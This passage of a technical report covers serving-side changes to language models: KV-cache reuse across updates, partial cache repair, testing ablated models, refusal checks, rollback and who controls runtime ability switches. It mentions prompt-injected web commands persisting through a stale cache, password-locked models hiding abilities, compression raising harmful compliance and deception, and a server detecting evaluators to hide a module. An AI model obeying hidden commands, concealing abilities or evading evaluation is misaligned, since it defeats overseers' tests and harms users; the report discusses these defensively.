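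The developers of Motif 3, a model with 314 billion parameters, keep the cache instead. As Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) explains, the servers pause briefly after each training step, receive the new weights and continue every unfinished request with its existing entries. Two measures limit the effect on training. The system discards attempts that are more than one training step old, and it weights each token by

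w = probability under the current model / probability when generated

A token that had a probability of 0.10 when the server generated it and now has a probability of 0.20 counts double (w = 2). The system limits w to between 0.2 and 5. This weighting can also account for a stale cache if the recorded probability is the one the server actually used. The Allen Institute for AI also keeps the cache when it trains its Olmo 3 models.

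Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, measured what recomputing the cache after each update would gain. They compared next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which for distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) × log(p(i) / q(i)), summed over all tokens i

The researchers saved a copy of a model with 7 billion parameters after every training step. They then generated texts of up to 2,048 tokens, switching to the next copy every 64 tokens, so that one text could span 32 updates. They did this both with the stale cache and with a cache recomputed at every switch. They compared each version with text written entirely by the newest copy, using a divergence that is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. At all three points in training that they tested, the stale cache gave only a slightly higher divergence than the recomputed one. Both versions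 stayed closer to the newest model than text written entirely by an old copy did.

Piché and colleagues therefore keep the cache. They write that recomputing it would use the chips efficiently but would still reduce the amount of text generated. Their system learned about twice as fast as one that alternates between generation and training. That gain comes from updating the weights without waiting for requests to finish, so it does not show how much time keeping the cache saves.

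These results apply to small changes and fairly short texts. One training step changes the weights very little, but a new release of a model may differ from the last by thousands of steps.

### Reusing a cache across released versions

*Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?* (Tao, Jin and Zhao, 2026) tested four such releases. In each, the new version has the same design and size as the old one. The old version processed a long text, and the new version then read a question and answered it using the old version's cache. For comparison, the new version also answered the same questions using its own cache.

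The main test measures how well a model finds a single fact. The text contains a list of paired words, and the model is given one word and must name its partner. There is about one pair for every 16 tokens, or roughly 2,000 pairs at 32,000 tokens. The test has 192 questions at each length. The table shows the number of correct answers at 32,000 tokens, calculated from the percentages in the study.

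| Update | Correct with own cache | Broken by reuse | Repaired by reuse | Correct with old cache | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 188 | 1 | 1 | 188 | 0.53% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 166 | 7 | 15 | 174 | 4.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 49 | 13 | 24 | 60 | 26.53% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 106 | 83 | 2 | 25 | 78.30% |

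In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, the new version answered 49 of 192 questions correctly (25.5 per cent) with its own cache and 60 (31.3 per cent) with the old version's cache. Reusing the old cache corrected 24 wrong answers but broke 13 right ones, more than a quarter of the original 49. An operator who compared only the two accuracies would conclude that reuse was harmless. Reuse could correct answers because the old version was better at this task, scoring 55.7 per cent with its own cache.

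Tao and colleagues suggest that larger models with stronger retrieval tolerate cache reuse better. Four updates are too few to establish this, because they also differ in other ways. The Qwen model, which is the smallest, had large losses even after the researchers aligned how its two versions encode positions. But its update also switched from a version that reasons at length before answering to one that answers directly.

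Cache reuse that works well at one context length may not work well at another. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, reuse and the model's own cache performed almost equally up to 64,000 tokens, but reuse was 8.3 percentage points worse at 256,000 tokens and 4.7 points worse at 512,000.

Another option tested was to translate the old cache with a linear formula, fitted on 500 documents, that predicts the new version's entries from the old version's. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised accuracy at 32,000 tokens from 31.3 to 40.1 per cent but lowered it at 16,000 tokens from 65.1 to 59.4 per cent. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at 512,000 tokens, translation lowered the score from 61.5 to 40.1 per cent.

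### Faster answers, and different ones

For the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, Tao and colleagues also measured speed and quality on 585 questions about longer documents or stories. The speedup is the median improvement in the time until the first token appears. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer.

| Test | Median length in tokens | Speedup | Score with own cache | Score with old cache |
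|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (F1) | 14,320 | 5.08 | 69.3 | 66.3 |
| MultiFieldQA (F1) | 7,666 | 2.51 | 45.9 | 46.2 |
| 2WikiMQA (F1) | 6,369 | 2.10 | 61.7 | 54.7 |
| BABILong (accuracy) | 1,712 | 0.86 | 59.0 | 58.7 |

On the shortest texts, loading the old cache from storage took longer than computing a new one. The score fell clearly on only two tests, HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA, both of which require the model to combine facts from several places.

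The scores don't reflect all of the changes. On MultiFieldQA the average score hardly moved, but only 41 per cent of the answers were identical. In 46 per cent, the first token was the same but a later one differed, so checking only the first token would have missed those changes. Some of these changes are harmless. When asked which of two bands was still together, the model answered "Switchfoot" with its own cache and wrote a full sentence naming Switchfoot with the old one. Another question asked where a man's father died. The model answered Washington, D.C., with its own cache and St. Louis, which the text connects with the son, with the old one.

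### How the old model's reading of instructions carries over

A cache can transfer instruction-following behaviour as well as facts. Tao and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash's cache to Flash-Base, the same model before it was trained to follow instructions. The cached text included the word pairs and an instruction to return only the answer. With its own cache, Flash-Base usually repeated the question and scored 0 per cent. With the instruction-trained model's cache, it scored 91.15 per cent at 2,000 tokens, although its weights had not changed. The advantage shrank as the text got longer, to 35.4 per cent at 32,000 tokens.

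The cached entries therefore carried the other model's handling of the instruction as well as the data. This matters if an operator replaces a model because it responds badly to certain instructions. Suppose the old version obeyed commands hidden in a web page, and the new version has learned to ignore them. If the server keeps the old version's cache of that page, the new version may still act on the commands. Tao and colleagues tested only harmless questions, so nobody knows how often refusals or similar safeguards would fail this way.

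### A test on ordinary text can miss the damage

To compare predictions in more detail, Tao and colleagues define functional cache divergence. Let p be the new model's next-token probabilities with its own cache, q the probabilities with the old cache, and m their average. The divergence is

(50 / ln 2) × [KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)]

The difference between the predictions ranges from 0, when they are identical, to 100, when they have no token in common. For the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, the average on the word-pair test rose from 2.87 at 512 tokens to 30.62 at 32,000. When the model continued ordinary educational web pages, the average stayed between 3.04 and 3.64 at every length.

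This is probably because neighbouring words and grammar help the model predict ordinary text, whereas it can recall which word was paired with an arbitrary word only from the cache. An operator who tests a reused cache only on ordinary prose may therefore miss the problem. Piché and colleagues measured divergence on the model's own solutions to mathematical problems, which may also depend more on recent text than on a single distant fact.

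The researchers also traced how the error from an old cache spread through the layers. When they gave the new model the old cache at layer 37 alone, that layer's attention output changed by 0.019 relative to its normal size. When they kept the correct cache at layer 37 but used old ones in the lower layers, the output changed by 0.473. Most of the error therefore reached layer 37 through the residual stream.

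Repairing only the upper layers of a cache may achieve little. In four cases where reusing the cache had broken an answer, restoring the correct cache in layers 36 to 42 fixed one. Replacing the attention output in those layers with the correct values fixed all four.

### Repairing part of the cache

CacheReforge recomputes entries from the lowest affected layer upwards and stops when the remaining error is small. Cao and colleagues designed it for a LoRA adapter that continues to learn while the base model stays fixed. To restart at layer r, the server needs each token's residual stream at that layer's input, which CacheReforge saves during the original prefill. In a model like Llama 3.1 70B, one saved restart point would take 16,384 bytes per token, or 5 per cent of the size of the KV cache.

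The server runs the whole text through layers r to b − 1 with the current adapter and overwrites their cache entries. It keeps the old entries from layer b upwards. It records which adapter version produced each layer's entries, because after a few repairs the cache contains entries from several versions.

The theory says how much error the remaining old entries can cause. Let z(b) be the model's next-token scores, before softmax, when the entries below layer b are new and the rest are old. Refreshing one more layer changes the scores by

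v(b) = z(b) − z(b+1)

Adding up the sizes of these changes for all the layers that are still old gives

T = Σ ‖v(ℓ)‖, summed over layers ℓ from b to the top

where ‖v‖ is the length of the vector v. The total error in the scores is the sum of the v's, so its length is at most T. Cao and colleagues then prove that

KL ≤ T² / 4

where KL compares the correct probabilities with those from the partly repaired cache. To keep the KL divergence within 0.05, it is enough that T is at most 2 × √0.05, or about 0.45. Suppose three layers are still old and refreshing them would change the scores by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. T is 0.6, so the bound is 0.09, which is too high. If the server also recomputes the first of the three, T falls to 0.3 and the bound to 0.0225.

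The most probable token is certain to stay the same if T is less than half the gap between the two highest scores. When the model is confident, this gap is wide, so the cache can be older without changing the token.

A running server cannot use these guarantees directly. To calculate T, it would have to compute the correct cache, which is the work it is trying to avoid. CacheReforge uses an estimate instead:

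risk(ℓ) = distance(ℓ) / δ(ℓ)

The distance measures how much the adapter's weights have changed since layer ℓ's entries were computed. The threshold δ is roughly the smallest distance at which that layer needed repair in earlier tests. If the risk reaches 1 in any layer, the server recomputes everything from r up to the highest such layer. This rule has no proven error limit.

### How often a partial repair is enough

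Cao and colleagues tested 72 cases on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, varying the part of the adapter that changed, its layer and the number of updates. They accepted a cache if the KL divergence was at most 0.05, the most probable token agreed at least 99 per cent of the time and the task score fell by at most 0.01. The old cache passed without repair in 37 cases and after a partial repair in 18. In the other 17, the server had to recompute every affected layer.

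The 37 cases include nine in which only the last layer's feed-forward block had changed. No cache entry depends on that block, so those nine could not have failed. The cache's age was also a poor guide to whether it needed full repair, which was necessary in 5 of 24 cases after one update and 8 of 24 after 16 updates.

In 50 of the 72 cases, recomputing more layers increased the error at some point, because errors from different layers can cancel and recomputing one of those layers removes the cancellation. An operator therefore cannot assume that a partial repair that covers more layers is safer than a smaller one that has passed a test.

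The main experiment applied 32 updates in a row to a model with 7 billion parameters. The times are the total time spent maintaining the cache through all 32 updates.

| Method | Layers recomputed | Time | KL divergence | HotpotQA score | 2WikiMQA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute everything | 100% | 50.26 s | 0 | 9.41 | 9.40 |
| Recompute all affected layers | 50% | 28.75 s | 0 | 9.41 | 9.40 |
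| CacheReforge | 5.44% | 3.42 s | 0.0335 | 9.13 | 9.16 |
| Keep the old cache | 0% | 0.31 s | 0.4385 | 7.95 | 9.03 |

On average, CacheReforge left the cache alone after 26.6 of the 32 updates. Its most probable first token matched the correct one 94 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the old cache. The task scores are too low to reveal much about quality, since even the fully recomputed model scored under 10 out of 100. The method in the second row may be the most useful for an operator who needs exact results, because it gives the same answers as a full prefill in little more than half the time.

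In another of their experiments, keeping the old cache eliminated the benefit of training an adapter. After 32 updates, the model's HotpotQA score had risen from 7.07 to 16.36 with a fresh cache, but it was 7.01 with the old one. For the first four updates, the KL divergence had stayed below 0.007.

All of this evidence comes from small adapters on models with at most 7 billion parameters, and the 32-update comparison changed only one value matrix in a middle layer. If an operator replaces all the weights, every layer is affected, so recomputing the affected layers means rerunning the whole prefill. A partial repair might still work in that case, but Cao and colleagues did not test it, and the thresholds would need new measurements.

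### A rule for choosing

The safest default is to clear every stale entry and recompute it from the text. An operator should always do this when removing a dangerous ability, when running a test whose result must apply to a single version, and when releasing a new version to the public without measurements of how reusing old entries affects it. The operator also has to clear copies stored outside the chips. Tao and colleagues loaded their old caches from files, and a server that stores cache blocks in files can load them again even after a restart.

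If the change affects only upper layers and the server has saved a restart point below them, the server can recompute just those layers and get the same result with less work. Entries that the change cannot affect, such as those from before the invocation point of an Activated LoRA adapter, need no action.

Keeping the cache is reasonable in reinforcement learning, where each update is small, the system discards old attempts, and the training formula can correct for the difference. Partial repair is suitable when an adapter changes often and the texts are long, provided the operator has calibrated the repair for that model and task and can accept a few different answers.

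Before keeping the cache for a new release, an operator should test the release with the old cache at the longest context length in use, on questions whose answers appear only once in the text. The test should count broken answers separately from repaired ones and include the instructions that matter most for safety. If too many answers break, the operator can spread out the work of clearing the cache by immediately giving new requests a new salt and recomputing the cache for running requests a few at a time.

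Clearing the cache does not remove the text that the old model has already generated. If that text is half of a dangerous answer, the new model will process it during prefill and may continue it. In that case the operator also has to abort the request and delete the text.

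## Testing a model after a component has been changed

Once the cache holds nothing from the old version, the operator can test the changed model. The operator first checks that the server applied the intended change, then that the target ability is gone, that other abilities are intact, that the model still refuses what it should, and finally that undoing the change restores the old model exactly. The order matters because an early failure makes later results meaningless. If a mask never took effect, for example, good scores on other abilities are just the old model's scores.

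### Checking that the change took effect

Version labels and checksums show which numbers are in memory, but the server may not be using them, because a captured graph can go on reading an old address. After an ablation, the operator can read the component's output during a forward pass and confirm that it is zero or the chosen replacement value. The model's answers are a less reliable check because other components may compensate. When Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten attention heads in Pythia-410M at low precision, those heads contributed 1.70 points less to the correct answer's margin, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

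Tests should run on the same software and settings that users will get. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared compressed models with their originals. In vLLM, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7 per cent, while the original scored 57.2 per cent. The same 4-bit version lost much less accuracy in another program, so the researchers suspect a bug in vLLM.

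### Why a low score does not prove removal

A model that fails every virology question may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge but no longer show it. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often made these models show the ability without the password. GRAM's developers used similar brief retraining, called elicitation fine-tuning, to test for hidden knowledge.

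When an edited model is retrained to see whether removed knowledge returns, the training text must not contain the answers to the test questions, or the model can learn them from the text. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) used paragraphs about each removed concept that left out direct answers, so any recovery had to draw on something the model still contained. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) trained edited models on the removed secret itself, which came back within one to three steps. This is weaker evidence that the secret had remained in the model, because the same training can teach it to a model that never knew it. The paper also used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe still detected the secret in the edited model, which is better evidence.

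The form of the training text also matters. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten facts returned after training on sentences of the same form about other people or things, but not after training on texts about the same people or things in a different format. In an earlier benchmark, topic mattered most, so an operator should try both kinds of text.

The final questions should also go beyond the removed text. *Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the term "machine unlearning", recommends testing skills that a model could have derived from that text. For example, a model that cannot repeat a laboratory protocol may still be able to find a mistake in one.

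### How much training to use, and what a rebound means

The elicitation budget should reflect the resources an attacker could have. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens per subject, or 0.003 per cent of their 800-million-parameter models' pretraining text. They used the same amount for every model size, so the test became milder relative to pretraining as the models grew. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) cites two larger tests of filtered models. In one, models with 6.9 billion parameters resisted training on 300 million tokens, or 0.055 per cent of their pretraining text. In the other, less than 0.2 per cent was enough to fully restore a medical ability in smaller models. A single budget can therefore mislead, and it is more informative to measure the score at several budgets, continuing until it levels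 off or the budget exceeds what a plausible attacker has.

A rebound does not always mean that the knowledge was hidden in the model. Marosi and Antal trained chess models on ordinary games but gave them no training signal for moves made in reply to a check. When they later added that signal, the most advanced version of each model reached a fixed level of skill with less than 1 per cent of the tokens that a new model needed, or between 3 and 7.5 per cent including a warm-up without the new signal. The models had already learned most of what the skill requires from the rest of the games.

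To tell whether a change removed an ability or only suppressed it, an operator needs a comparison model that never learned the ability. If the changed model relearns it much faster than the comparison model learns it, the change probably suppressed it. Marosi and Antal compared chess models that had never learned to answer checks with others that had learned and then lost the skill. Starting from the same score, the untaught models needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to reach the target. The gap was smaller for English grammar in a model with 300 million parameters, where the ratio ranged from 0.8 to 2.7.

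Training that does not teach the skill more clearly separates models that have unlearned it from models that were never taught it. After 12 steps of such training, chess models that had unlearned the skill through reversed training updates again put 81 to 91 per cent of the relevant probability on legal replies. The untaught models changed by less than 3 percentage points. Training on ordinary instructions similarly restored biology knowledge to Jin and colleagues' models.

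A scrambled rule served as a control. It was as hard to learn from scratch as the real rule, but the trained chess models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it. Their advantage was therefore specific to the real rule, not just a result of learning well in general.

The score before elicitation is a poor predictor of the test's result. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of models from 207 runs that started near the lowest possible score, and tried to predict which model in each pair would relearn with less text. The starting score predicted this correctly in 53 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. The performance of a fully taught model at the same stage of general training predicted it correctly in 85 per cent.

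A model that passes the test has only been shown to resist the texts, training methods and budgets that the operator tried. Someone with better data may still restore the ability through fine-tuning, and a user may supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Fine-tuning is a greater risk when the weights are published, because anyone can then do it. If the model stays on the operator's servers, outsiders can fine-tune it only if the operator offers that service.

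### How many questions are enough

Tests of other abilities should include tasks that require the model to write an exact answer. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. None of the models kept more than 7 per cent of its original score in mathematics or in calling software functions. After losing two of its 16 layers, Llama-3.2-1B did no better than guessing on a knowledge test, even though it kept 76 per cent of its original score. That original score was only 32 per cent, and guessing gives 25 per cent.

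Small losses require large tests. The best method is to give both versions the same questions and count only the answers that change between right and wrong, which the statistician Quinn McNemar proposed in 1947. The number of questions needed is approximately

N = p × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where p is the share of answers that change in either direction and δ is the fall in accuracy that the operator wants to detect. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size.

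A reasonable value for p is 10 per cent. Research cited in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) found that compression changed 5 to 13.6 per cent of answers even when accuracy fell by less than 2 per cent. To detect a 2-point fall, the operator then needs

0.10 × 7.84 / 0.02² = 1,960 questions

About 196 answers would change. If the model were no worse, roughly half of these would change from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, and the difference between the two counts would exceed 27 about one time in 20. A 2-point fall in accuracy produces an average difference of 39, for example 118 answers that became wrong and 79 that became right. Detecting a 1-point fall takes four times as many questions. If the operator only wants to know whether the model got worse, a one-sided test needs about 1,550 questions to detect a 2-point fall.

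Comparing the overall scores of the original and changed models as if they had answered different questions wastes most of the information gained from testing both on the same questions. With this method, it would take 9,800 questions to detect a 2-point fall for models that answer about half the questions correctly.

An operator can also shorten the test by leaving out questions whose answers rarely change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times with some randomness and found that the result was the same every time for almost half of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark. The remaining questions accounted for 2,116 of the 2,472 answers that changed under 4-bit compression. This shortcut is riskier after an ablation, because the ablated model may consistently fail questions that the original always answered correctly.

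Combining results from many subjects can hide a loss in one of them, as the average did for masked experts. Kübler and colleagues therefore test both the combined results and the largest fall in any one subject. For an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, the fall in overall accuracy was 0.11 points, which was not statistically significant, but the largest fall in a single subject was. Running several tests raises the chance of a false alarm, to as much as 15 per cent for three tests at the 5 per cent level.

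### Testing refusal separately

A model can lose some of its safety training while keeping its accuracy. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied a common way to speed up mixture-of-experts models, running fewer experts for each token. They kept about two thirds of the usual number and gave the models 472 harmful requests, worded to discourage refusal. Qwen1.5-MoE complied with 46.6 per cent of the requests before the change and 65.0 per cent after it. Compliance also rose significantly in two other models, by 9.5 and 6.6 percentage points. All three models' MMLU scores fell by less than 2 points.

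The effect varied between models and prompts. Moonlight and Qwen3 became safer, and Qwen1.5-MoE showed no overall change when the harmful requests came without the added wording. The size of the effect also depended on who judged the answers. The automated judge found a rise of 18.4 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, while human annotators found a rise of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful answers.

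Other kinds of change can also make a model refuse less often. After Dhoka and colleagues removed layers from four models, refusal rates for unsafe requests fell from 66–97 per cent to 29–51 per cent. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, switched off parts of Llama-2-7B while it was running. With 30 per cent of the selected parts off, the model refused 38 per cent of test prompts under an ordinary method and 57 per cent under one that protected parts linked to safety. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports that storing the KV cache in 4 bits reversed 75 per cent of a Qwen model's refusals in long adversarial conversations but none of a Mistral model's. Perplexity did not reliably reveal such losses.

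One possible reason is that safety training can depend on only a few components. In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) train models to refuse while gradually removing the neurons they rely on for refusal, so that other parts learn to refuse too. These models were much more robust to having components removed later.

The ten benchmarks Huawei used to test masked experts did not measure refusal, so they could not have detected its loss. One safety test also cannot replace another. In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), a compressed model became more willing to deceive while still following instructions well, and its refusals changed independently of both.

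Refusal tests should report two rates separately, the share of unsafe requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered. In Dhoka and colleagues' tests, the original Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97 per cent of unsafe requests and answered 49 per cent of harmless ones. After they removed layers and retrained the model with one method, it refused 50 per cent of unsafe requests and answered 94 per cent of harmless ones. The average of the two rates hardly changed, from 73 to 72 per cent, so reporting only the average would have hidden the drop in refusals of unsafe requests.

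Failing to find a significant change does not show that refusal is intact. According to the formula above, a test with 472 prompts and 10 per cent of results changing has a fair chance of detecting only changes of about 4 percentage points or more. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues therefore count refusal as unchanged only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the change lies within 3 points of zero. They set this margin after testing their first two models. Running and judging their full set of 1,416 requests takes only minutes on one GPU.

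The paper also offers a repair for this particular change, called SafeStart, which runs the usual number of experts on the prompt and the first eight tokens of the answer, then reduces the number. On the three affected models, this left the rate of harmful answers within 1.3 points of the original and kept at least 85 per cent of the gain in speed at moderate batch sizes. It did not help against every adversarial prompt. In longer conversations, the server would also have to record the number of experts in each cache label, because a later request could otherwise reuse entries computed with fewer experts.

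### Checking that the change can be undone

An operator can verify most of an undo by comparing the server's state with records made before the change. If the server saved checksums of the weights and copies of the masks and routing tables, these should match exactly after the undo. Comparing the model's answers checks for problems these records miss, such as stale cache entries, but some answers will differ even if the undo succeeded.

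Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings and no deliberate randomness, and 1.3 per cent of the answers still changed between right and wrong. Using a different chip, number of chips or serving program changed 2.4 to 2.8 per cent. Computers round numbers after each operation, so adding them in a different order can change the result slightly and occasionally change which token the model chooses. Testers therefore have to run the original model at least twice before changing a component, to measure how much its answers vary without the change. If two original runs differ on 1.3 per cent of answers, and the model differs from the original on 5 per cent after the change is undone, the component probably hasn't been fully restored.

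### Sixteen profiles or a million

A model with removable modules is a different model in each configuration. Each extra module doubles the number of configurations, so GRAM's four modules give 16, and twenty modules would give 1,048,576. Testing every configuration of a twenty-module model on one server, at ten minutes each, would take about 20 years.

The simplest solution is to offer fewer profiles. A developer with twenty modules may need only a public profile, one for vaccine laboratories and one for security companies. The operator can test those three thoroughly, and the server can reject every other combination.

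If customers can choose freely which modules are on, the operator has to rely partly on composability, meaning that a module has the same effect whichever others are on. GRAM offers some evidence of this, since it kept its virology performance with all four modules on, a combination it never saw in training. Roland and colleagues also increased the number of modules from 4 to 20 in their small models trained on children's stories. The models still performed close to the baseline on the topics left on, but they retained slightly more of the removed topics as the number of modules grew.

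An operator can look for interference without testing every combination. For twenty modules, eight well-chosen profiles cover every pair in all four states: both on, both off, and each on without the other. In the first profile, all modules are off. Each module is then on in four of the other seven profiles, with a different set of four for each module. Any two of these sets share at least one profile, and each includes at least one that the other lacks. There are 35 such sets, so the method works for up to 35 modules. A poor result shows that something interferes, and further tests can identify the modules responsible. The method may still miss problems that occur only with a particular combination of three modules.

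Such evidence can replace many tests of ordinary abilities but is a poor substitute for testing refusal, which none of the GRAM experiments measured. It also does not apply to other kinds of change. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) found that removing experts increased the losses from compressing weights and caches, so separate tests would have underestimated the combined damage. Every profile offered should therefore have its own refusal test, and the elicitation test should cover at least the profiles with the most modules turned on, because related modules may supply some of what a missing module contained.

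### Faults that reached users first

Even thorough tests can miss a fault that appears only once a model is in use. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three such faults in its Claude models, none of which involved a deliberate change to the models.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or rolled back |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | from 4 September |
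| A wrong setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable | 25 August | by 2 September |
| A compiler fault could drop the most probable token | 25–26 August | 4–12 September |

The first fault initially affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests made it worse, and it peaked at 16 per cent two days later. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users were affected much more than average.

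The second fault put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers. According to Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Claude Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours. The third fault, in the compiler, shows that removing an old fix can be as risky as adding something new. In December 2024, Anthropic had worked around a related problem, which unintentionally hid the compiler fault. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had solved the underlying problem.

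Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups. It says these checks did not reveal the damage because the evaluations were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had seen problems. A fault that affects 0.8 per cent of requests can lower an average score by at most 0.8 points. By the formula above, detecting a fall of that size takes about 12,250 paired questions, which must pass through the same distribution system as users' requests. Anthropic has since said that it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

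A similar problem occurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints from March and April to three changes in the software around the model. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, and later that month a faulty update began deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions on every turn. In April, the company added an instruction to keep answers short. The faulty update passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and a 3 per cent drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions before Anthropic explained the causes. The company now promises longer observation periods, broader evaluations and gradual releases for changes that might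 reduce the model's intelligence.

### Trial release and rollback

In a trial release, the operator should randomly assign conversations to the changed model, because volunteers or employees may use it differently from other people. The comparison group should run on servers started at the same time as those running the changed model, so that no one mistakes a difference in server age or cache state for an effect of the change.

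If privacy rules allow, the operator can first test the new model without risk to users by sending it copies of real requests and discarding its answers. The operator runs the old and new models on the same text and compares their next-token probabilities using KL divergence. Comparing two copies of the old model in the same way shows how much difference is ordinary noise. The largest differences matter more than the average, because a fault that ruins one token in a thousand barely changes the average.

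This comparison covers only the probabilities that the model computes. Anthropic's compiler fault occurred later, when the server used those probabilities to choose a token. To detect such faults, the operator can have the old model score the text that the new server produced. Tokens to which the old model assigns almost no probability should be rare. If they become common, either the new model or its way of choosing tokens has changed. Simple counts can also help, and Anthropic has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

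The operator should decide before the trial which results will end it. The trial should stop immediately after a failed checksum, unreadable text, or a single answer generated using two versions of the weights in a service that does not allow this. Other results need a statistical test, such as a rise in harmful answers beyond the 3-point margin, more refusals of harmless requests, or more complaints than in the comparison group. Repeated checks require a stricter threshold, because twenty independent checks at the 5 per cent level have a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. A level of 0.25 per cent for each check keeps the total chance below 5 per cent.

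Operators need to be able to link complaints to the change that may have caused them. Anthropic saw complaints increase on 29 August but did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change in distribution. If the operator records the weight version, adapter, profile and server that produced the answer with each complaint, it can see within hours whether complaints are unusually common for any of them.

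For most changes, rollback means returning to the old version. If the change was meant to remove a dangerous ability, the old version is the greater risk, and the operator needs a different fallback, such as a smaller model without that ability or a profile with more modules turned off. If neither is available, the operator may have to stop the service until the new version works.

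## Who may change a running model, and how changes are recorded

If one ability of a model proves dangerous, an operator who can switch it off may not have to stop the whole service. But someone can also use the switch to turn the ability back on. Whether the switch makes the model easier to oversee depends on who controls it and whether anyone else can check how they used it.

### The case for runtime switches

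Suppose that 1 per cent of a service's million daily requests use a cybersecurity module, and the operator suspects that criminals have found a way to misuse it. Stopping the service affects a million requests a day, while switching off the module affects 10,000. The operator should act when

p > cost of acting / harm avoided

where p is the probability that the suspicion is correct. If the harm would be 50 times as costly as a day's shutdown, a shutdown makes sense only when p is above 2 per cent. Switching off the module costs about a hundredth as much, so it makes sense when p is above 0.02 per cent. The operator can therefore act on much weaker evidence.

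A switch also works quickly because a mask takes effect at the next step, but the operator still has to end the affected requests and clear their cache entries.

Switches also let an operator grant access by need, for example by turning on a virology module only for vaccine laboratories. If the model is instead trained to refuse everyone else, the knowledge stays active and a clever prompt may get around the refusal. A prompt can't turn on a module if the server sets the switch based only on the user's account, not the text of the request.

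These arguments assume that the ability is confined to the module. If it isn't, the operator still needs a way to stop the whole system. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interrupt it.

### The case against them

Switching off part of a model can be a much weaker safeguard than removing it. Shilov and colleagues needed 92 million tokens of biology text to restore what they had ablated from a small model. If the part is switched off but still in the server's memory, an attacker only has to change one number to restore it.

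The operator can reduce this risk by keeping the module's weights off the public servers, but the laboratories then need their own servers, which reduces the saving from a shared deployment. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the weights are absent from the public servers or only masked, since Jin and colleagues got nearly the same test scores with masked and deleted experts.

Switches also weaken outside review. An evaluator may approve one profile in March, and in April users may get a combination that nobody has tested. This can happen by accident, or a dishonest company could do it on purpose. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. A server could similarly detect an evaluator's account and switch off a dangerous module.

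Anyone who can disable a hazardous ability can usually enable it too. An employee with the right key could turn on the virology module for one account, use it for ten minutes and turn it off again. Customers and governments can also pressure the operator to enable an ability. A company whose model never learned virology can truthfully tell them that the model lacks that ability.

Supporters of the switch compare it with leaving a dangerous ability on for everyone, while critics compare it with leaving the ability out of the model. The switch exposes fewer people to the ability than the first option but more than the second, so the case for it is strongest when some users have a legitimate need for the ability. If nobody does, the developer should leave it out, or delete it and destroy the spare copies.

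### Administrator keys and network limits

SGLang requires a separate administrator key for the commands that pause the server, replace its weights and change its version label. The server rejects these commands if they come with a customer's ordinary key, and it rejects them from everyone if the operator hasn't set an administrator key.

The server can check only that the sender has the key, so if five engineers share it, the server cannot tell which of them sent a command. The key also permits every command on the list, so a person who replaces the weights can also write the version label that is supposed to identify those weights. An operator can improve this by putting a gateway in front of the server. Each engineer logs in to the gateway under their own name, and it forwards only the commands that engineer may use.

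vLLM keeps the loading of adapters at runtime switched off until the operator enables it. The plugin that downloads adapters on request accepts only public repositories on the operator's list, but the developers still call such downloads insecure and unsuitable for production. Anyone who can alter a listed repository may be able to change what the server runs, without having any key to the server itself.

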